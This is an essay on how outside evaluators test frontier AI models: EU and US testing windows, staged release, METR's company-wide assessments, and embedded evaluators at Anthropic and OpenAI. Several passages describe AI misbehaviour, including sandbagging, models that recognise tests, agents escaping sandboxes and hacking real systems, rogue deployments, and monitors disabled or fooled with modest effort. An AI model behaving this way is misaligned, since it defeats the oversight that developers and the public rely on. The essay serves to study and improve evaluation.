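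A developer can also go ahead if it searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The 20 days for the call are separate from the 20 days for testing and would take eight weeks in total if one followed the other, so a developer should open the call well before the model is ready. So few organisations can do this work securely that a search could realistically fail.

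### Drafting and enforcement

Independent experts wrote the Code quickly, over several drafts. In the *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs called it a work in progress and noted that they had little time to respond to comments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the rush showed in unfinished parts of each version. But in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he also welcomed the decision to allow assessors who aren't EU citizens. The final text has no nationality requirement either, so an American organisation such as METR can do the assessments.

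Industry objected during the drafting that many commitments for the most advanced models were too prescriptive, would lock in practices that were still changing quickly, and would divert companies' effort from safety to compliance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators (measurable targets) and had 16 commitments for these models, and the final version has ten. The objection is also partly met by giving 20 days only as an example, since developers can depart from it if they have a good reason.

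According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them by requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls were due to start a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On that timetable, the Commission has had these powers for about four months. The short windows for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fell in the year when new models already had to comply but the Commission couldn't yet act. Because the Code sets no fixed length, a dispute over a short window would probably depend on whether the developer could show that it was long enough for the methods the evaluators used.

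### Three levels of access, two with the same length

Charnock and colleagues try to make the Code's idea of appropriate access more concrete by defining three access levels (AL):

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
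| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum length and differ only in depth and information. Besides the usual grey-box tools, AL2 lets evaluators change how the model selects words and see its safety filters' responses. The developer also describes its own tests in more detail.

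The paper's text is less consistent than its tables. It describes AL2 as having longer windows and says that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones, but elsewhere it argues that 20 business days are enough to do both.

AL1's black-box access is based on what companies already provide, but its length comes from the Code, so even the lowest level would give evaluators more time than almost any of them is known to have had. Charnock and colleagues found no company that gave outsiders more than 20 business days.

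The depth of evaluators' access can matter more than its length. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, for which METR had two to three weeks. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it had limited access to important information. The institute argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning, which five more days of the same access would not have provided.

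Like the Code, AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, ties access to its purpose. METR's Beth Barnes and Chris Painter co-wrote it with others. Evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", in the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The standard also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, facts about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses, where they need these to produce trustworthy results.

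By the same reasoning, an evaluator looking for sandbagging should get more time than one running a multiple-choice test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that AEF-1 fits some evaluation projects imperfectly because it was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems, which are the kind discussed here. But developers and evaluators can disagree about what "sufficient" or "adequate" means, and the developer controls access.

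### A fixed minimum or a length scaled to risk

A fixed number of days is much easier to enforce than a requirement for "adequate" time. A regulator can count 20 days in an access log, but would need experts to decide whether 12 days were adequate. A minimum that binds every developer also removes the competitive advantage of rushing, and it gives evaluators a reason to turn down a three-day window regardless of their relationship with the company.

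A fixed minimum would also help evaluators plan their work, because they would know about each release at least four weeks ahead. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. An evaluator that wanted four people on each model for 20 business days would have needed twelve testers from late August. Earlier notice of release dates would help too, even if the testing windows stayed short, and would be very little burden on developers.

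Twenty business days is a long time for a minor update. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluation of that length would have taken half the time between the two releases. For a new kind of model, that may be too short, especially if evaluators have to invent new tests, as Apollo did for Opus 4.6.

A developer could also satisfy the rule while leaving the evaluator idle much of the time. Suppose an evaluator could do 60 runs a day, but the developer's usage cap allows only 15. The evaluator would get 300 runs in 20 days, the same number it could do in five days without the cap. A better rule would count only the days when the evaluator had a working connection to the right version and enough computing power to use it.

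Evaluators are also in short supply. A team that works 230 days a year can do 46 evaluations of five days or 11 of 20 days. If a longer minimum leaves teams fully booked, some developers may not find an evaluator and may release their models without outside testing.

Whether the team should test more models or test each one longer depends on the set-up time. If four models are equally likely to be dangerous, five days on each will find about 1.7 times as many dangers on average as 20 days on one, using the detection curve assumed earlier. But if every evaluation begins with three days of set-up, the single long evaluation finds about a quarter more than the four short ones. A minimum length therefore makes most sense for tests that take a long time to set up.

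The alternative is to scale the length of testing to the risk. The table compares both rules with no rule, using the earlier formula for the best length. The amounts are society's average gain from testing, minus the cost of delay. The assumed cost of a dangerous release is $50 billion to society and $5 billion to the developer. The minor update has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and adds 1% to revenue. The ordinary new model has a 5% chance and adds 5%, and the major advance has a 20% chance and adds 20%.

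| Model | No rule | Fixed 20 business days | Scaled to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 0 days: no gain | $12 million loss | 5 days: $3 million |
| Ordinary new model | 5 days: $0.76 billion | $1.74 billion | 34 days: $1.89 billion |
| Major advance | 5 days: $3.0 billion | $6.9 billion | 34 days: $7.6 billion |

With these invented numbers, the fixed rule provides most of the scaled rule's benefit. It wastes some money on minor updates, but the waste from about 80 updates would be needed to cancel the benefit from one ordinary new model. The larger problem is that it lets developers end testing of the riskiest models after 20 days.

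Scaling works only if someone other than the developer judges the risk, or if the rule relies on evidence outsiders can check. If a developer could rate the ordinary new model's chance of danger at 1% instead of 5%, the scaled length would drop from 34 days to 14, below the fixed minimum. Benchmark scores are harder to dispute, and the Code already uses them as a criterion for which models are similarly safe.

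A sensible compromise would be 20 business days by default, less for models that pass the similarly-safe test, and more when evaluators have to build new tests or find something worrying. The Code is already fairly close to this, but it doesn't seem to give evaluators a right to extra time, so they would have to persuade the developer or hope the Commission steps in.

### The American rules

The United States chose a voluntary system in 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that an executive order would let national security agencies review the models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes the order as asking companies to share previews of powerful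 models.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so if Tech Times has the number right, the American window is about as long as the European one. But the American window is voluntary, so a company can offer less time or none. The GPT-5.6 preview, which began later that month, lasted 13 days. The American framework also has a narrower purpose. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing hacking capabilities, while the Code also covers biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

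The details of the testing are secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

A coalition from the left and right has called for publication of the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, who were mostly left out of the preview. Smaller developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for the tests.

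Secrecy also weakens any minimum period the framework may contain, because outsiders can't check whether the testers got it. CAISI can test models in classified environments, so the public may never see some of the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". Some details of hacking tests could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of days testers had.

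### Who tests first

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and said one reason was that the companies are American. UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 before its release in February, so either the policy began after those tests or American authorities had already tested the model.

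The models were Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which went on sale on 22 September. UK AISI could test the public versions from that day, like anyone else. But it could no longer find problems before users got the models, and without the developers' help it couldn't test versions with the safeguards removed.

Testing in sequence either lengthens the total or shortens each tester's share. Suppose CAISI and UK AISI would each like 20 business days, and each has the same daily chance of finding a danger as in the earlier curve. If they search independently, the results are as follows:

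| Arrangement | Total business days | Days for each tester | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 20 | 20 | 96% |
| In sequence, full length | 40 | 20 | 96% |
| In sequence, same total | 20 | 10 | 80% |

For a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, a clean result leaves a risk of 0.2% in the first two cases and 1.1% in the third. The difference would be smaller if both institutes used similar methods, because they would often find the same things. The tester that goes second may lose more than half its time, since any overrun by the first comes out of its share. If the American review took 30 calendar days and UK AISI then got 20 business days, the two reviews would take more than eight weeks in total.

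Testing in sequence has some advantages. The second tester gets a later version of the model, probably closer to the one people will use. If the first tester shares its results, the second can also avoid repeating its work. A government may also reasonably want to know whether a model can break into government systems before a foreign agency, even a friendly one, finds out.

A short head start for CAISI would achieve much of this with less delay. If UK AISI began five business days after CAISI, both could have 20 business days and finish within 25. CAISI would have a week to look for anything too sensitive to share, though that might not be enough. Developers could also have a private American evaluator work on the Code's requirements while CAISI tests the model, since the reported request concerned foreign partners and the Code accepts evaluators from outside the EU.

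## Testing earlier and continuously instead of just before release

An outside evaluation that takes 20 business days doesn't have to delay a release if it starts while the developer still has at least 20 business days of other work to do. If a release is planned for 40 business days from now, an evaluation that starts today will finish 20 business days before the release, but one that starts in 30 business days will delay it by 10.

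Evaluators who start earlier can't test the version people will use, because it doesn't exist yet. Developers and evaluators have four main ways to deal with this: testing early checkpoints, releasing the model in stages, assessing a whole company at intervals, and letting evaluators work inside the company.

### Harm that comes before the release

Avoiding delay is one reason to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives another, and argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. Developers use their models internally, often long before release, and some of the most severe losses of control could happen then. A misaligned model might set up copies of itself inside the company without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor.

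Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts won't learn whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm. Finally, Apollo makes the familiar argument that models may recognise tests.

Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments, and that some of the escaped models hacked real systems.

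Apollo has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers accepted this argument. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, because a test in the week before launch can't prevent a break-in months earlier. Developers therefore have reason to start testing sooner, but they still need the final tests. Criminals outside the company get the model only when it is released, and the filters meant to stop them may be among the last things the developer finishes.

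### Early checkpoints and a short final check

The smallest change to current practice is to do most of the testing on an earlier checkpoint. When the final version arrives, the evaluator repeats the most informative tests and looks for differences.

UK AISI suggests one way to decide when to start: test a model if it beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks during training. These benchmarks cost little to run, so the developer could run them on many checkpoints and call in the evaluators only when one beat those scores.

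Early testing works better when the early checkpoint already has more of the final model's dangers. The table compares three plans. It is based on the detection curve assumed earlier and on a developer that has ten business days of other work left when the final version is ready.

| Plan | Release delay | Detection probability if 80% of dangers are present early | If 50% are present early |
|---|---|---|---|
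| 20 business days on the final version | 10 business days | 80% | 80% |
| 10 business days on the final version | None | 55% | 55% |
| 10 on an early checkpoint, then 10 on the final version | None | 75% | 67% |

Starting early is much better than just shortening the evaluation, but evaluators would find more with 20 days on the final version. Whether the difference justifies a delay depends on the stakes. Under the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance of danger, $50 billion of harm to society and a cost of $13 million per day of delay, waiting is better for society if the early checkpoint has less than about 79% of the final version's dangers. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would prefer the early start whatever that percentage.

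Nobody has measured this percentage, and it probably varies with the kind of danger. A model learns most of its biology in pretraining, so a fairly early checkpoint should already have that knowledge. Habits that come from later training are harder to catch early. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. An evaluator who tested only a checkpoint from the start of that stage would have underestimated the problem.

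When an evaluator tests both an early version of a model and the final one, the developer has to set up access twice and explain what changed between them. The evaluator may also waste days on faults that the developer would have fixed anyway. But if the evaluator finds a serious flaw six weeks before launch, the developer has time to retrain the model. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 would hardly have allowed that.

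Evaluators also learn little from an early checkpoint about safeguards the developer hasn't built yet, or about abilities that appear late and aren't covered by the final check. If evaluators get their first checkpoint near the end of training, the company's own staff and agents may already have used the model for weeks.

### Release in stages

A developer can also give the model to a small group of users first and add more as testing continues. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 worked this way, although the government had asked for it. Anthropic similarly limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing.

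For the developer, a staged release is still mostly a delay. If a four-week delay to a model that adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue puts $259 million at stake, giving early access to customers who account for 5% of that amount would save only $13 million. Giving it to customers who account for half would save about $130 million, but would also expose about ten times as many people to a model that outsiders hadn't finished testing.

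In return, the developer gets evidence from real use. If early customers use the model a million times without a bad event, and monitoring would have caught any that occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in a million on the rate of bad events. An evaluator's 1,200 clean test runs give a bound of 2,500 in a million. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its bad behaviour is also more likely to show up in real use. This evidence is only as good as the monitoring, and it applies to other customers only if they use the model in similar ways.

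Developers choose trustworthy partners for a preview, and twenty vetted companies won't show how criminals would use the model. Evaluators still have to attack the safeguards themselves. A staged release also does nothing about harm during training, and it's a poor way to discover a danger when a single occurrence would be catastrophic. It hardly works for a model with downloadable weights, because any early user could pass on a copy.

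### Assessment of a whole company

METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule independent of their releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

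METR had from 16 February to 16 March, or 21 weekdays, to assess four companies. The Code of Practice suggests about the same amount of time for evaluating a single model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

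METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report. One week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, without asking for their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. Part of the evidence came from the METR researcher who had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. According to METR, the researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.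 Testing a model on its own would not have revealed either result. The second result matters because current models do much of their planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read.

METR considers such periodic assessments a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment than assessing one model at its release. It also reports that the wider access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

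The companies had less control over publication than in many earlier evaluations, since they had no right to approve the public report. But they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes explicitly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information.

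The second protection weakens the report more. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the published version would have looked the same. Readers can still learn something about the four companies that stayed, but they can't assume those results are typical of the companies METR approached.

This kind of assessment doesn't delay releases, but it takes a lot of preparation. METR thanked company staff for their substantial effort on a process with no established template. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, says it helped structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements. A second round should need less negotiation.

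The main gap is the time between assessments. METR published on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Suppose assessments with the same schedule began every six months. If a dangerous model appeared at a random time, the next assessment would start 13 weeks later on average. The assessment would take four weeks and the reporting another nine, so the public would hear about the danger an average of half a year after it arose. The company would probably hear sooner, from its private report.

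### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Evaluators who stay inside the company all year don't have this gap. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's 12 September commitment to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei asked every other frontier developer to do the same.

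The first team began in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six people, with company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

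The fullest description of the terms is in Sizov (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but not what was redacted.

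These terms give Anthropic more control than Amodei's commitment suggested, particularly because Anthropic decides what falls into each category. But they restrict Anthropic more than the terms of METR's November assessment, which allowed it to redact anything non-public. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Whether the new terms would have protected that evidence depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions computing and training information as commercially sensitive, and an evaluator would need some of both to show how fast the company's research is moving.

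Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a large consulting firm, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Johnson, METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had employee-like access by the end of November. Anthropic writes that evaluators should have expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Of the three, Accenture meets these criteria least well, because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. The partnership is a small part of Accenture's revenue, but it gives the firm an interest in Claude's reputation.

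Embedded evaluators can follow a model from early training, read records of how people use it, and question the staff who built it. They don't have to guess which weeks will matter. But six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees and their agents do, so they will leave a great deal untested. Outsiders will also find it hard to check their work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

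### OpenAI's narrower version

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four organisations credible partners with valuable projects, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI gives evaluators access to some of the resources its researchers use, based on what each assessment needs.

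Apollo's agreement is the best documented. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days, compared with 80 for four people in a 20-day window. They will look for cases where models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The work covers four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

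Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is more unusual. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. The rule may help employees speak more freely, and it keeps unverified remarks out of the reports. But if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and no record of this existed, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

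METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far with reinforcement learning. METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's behaviour and of what the monitors flagged. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

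Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it will give the public less assurance than an evaluation meant mainly to inform outsiders.

These agreements are closer to long access windows than to embedding, meaning open-ended access, because an evaluator confined to one run or one four-month project can miss whatever happens outside it. They are still useful because Apollo and METR will both see models during training, which hardly any outside evaluator could do two years earlier.

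Other companies have promised less, or less clearly. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is looser than a promise of permanent access. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its own promises under the accord. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but it lasted only a month.

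### A permanent burden and a closer relationship

Embedded evaluators can remove most of the release delay, since they already know the model when the final version arrives and need only a short check, but the developer has to support them all year. At the $10,000 a day assumed earlier for a moderate level of help, 230 working days would cost $2.3 million. Four separate windows of 20 business days would cost $1.12 million. The extra $1.2 million is small compared with the $194 million at stake when a new model that adds 5% to revenue comes out 15 business days late.

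Finding the people is the greater difficulty, even more for evaluators than for developers. The six evaluators at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and teams of that size at all four companies in its pilot would take 24 people. Apollo Research makes a case for sharing specialists in a separate argument for outside assessments of training runs. It accepts that developers understand their own runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, requires other skills that an outside group can apply at several companies. This works only if such assessments become normal, because a group with one cooperative client cannot spread its costs.

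Long access also changes the relationship between evaluators and developers. In its account of the February pilot, METR admits that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced the silent exit option and how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although these could help customers and regulators. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices may have been reasonable. But its staff weren't permanently inside the companies during the pilot, and an evaluator that shares an office with a developer will have to make many more such choices.

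A small change in what evaluators report could cancel much of the benefit of extra time. Under the assumed detection curve, an evaluator with 100 business days finds nearly every danger it can find. If it then plays down one in five, the public hears about 80% of them, no more than it would hear from an outsider who had 20 business days and reported everything. The company would still learn about all of them from its embedded evaluators, so this would reduce public assurance more than safety.

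Anthropic and OpenAI could also withdraw access, since both granted it voluntarily, and an evaluator that has planned around permanent access has more to lose than one that comes for a week. Karpf objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. Even a sincere company could change its mind under commercial pressure. A contract could make withdrawal harder by requiring several months' notice and a public explanation before access ends. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

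Access also does not guarantee influence over the developer's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Neither the Anthropic terms nor the OpenAI agreements, as published, give evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. Continuous testing lets evaluators warn the company of a danger earlier than a pre-release test would, but the company decides what to do about it.

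### Bank supervisors as a precedent

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, because those examiners also see internal records, talk to staff and stay long enough to notice changes.

Bank supervision also suggests a way to reduce security risks. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that American bank regulators said in July 2026 they would restrict how they send and store highly sensitive information from banks. They will also notify banks of data compromises within 72 hours. One alternative to sending and storing the material is to review it on site. Evaluators who read sensitive transcripts on a developer's laptops in its offices have less reason to keep copies elsewhere. That would have helped in May, when a bug exposed output from sensitive models in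 METR's database.

The comparison is weaker on authority, because bank examiners' agency can order a bank to change its practices and METR has no such power. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners report mostly in confidence to their agency.

Legal authority hasn't always kept examiners independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. Those supervisors didn't need the banks' permission to be there, so Anthropic's power to end METR's access can't be the only threat to independence. Daily contact with a company may be enough to make evaluators defer to it.

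Evaluators can also come under pressure from government. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate that criticism. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI. A government body that employed or funded AI evaluators could protect them from pressure by the companies, but a later government could tell them to be less critical.

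Regulators can move bank examiners to a different bank before they become too attached to the one they supervise. AI evaluators could also rotate staff, for example by replacing two members of a six-person team each year. The new members would need time to learn the developer's systems, and a small organisation like METR may not have enough people to rotate. The developer would also have to agree to share confidential information with more outsiders, some of whom might later work for a rival.
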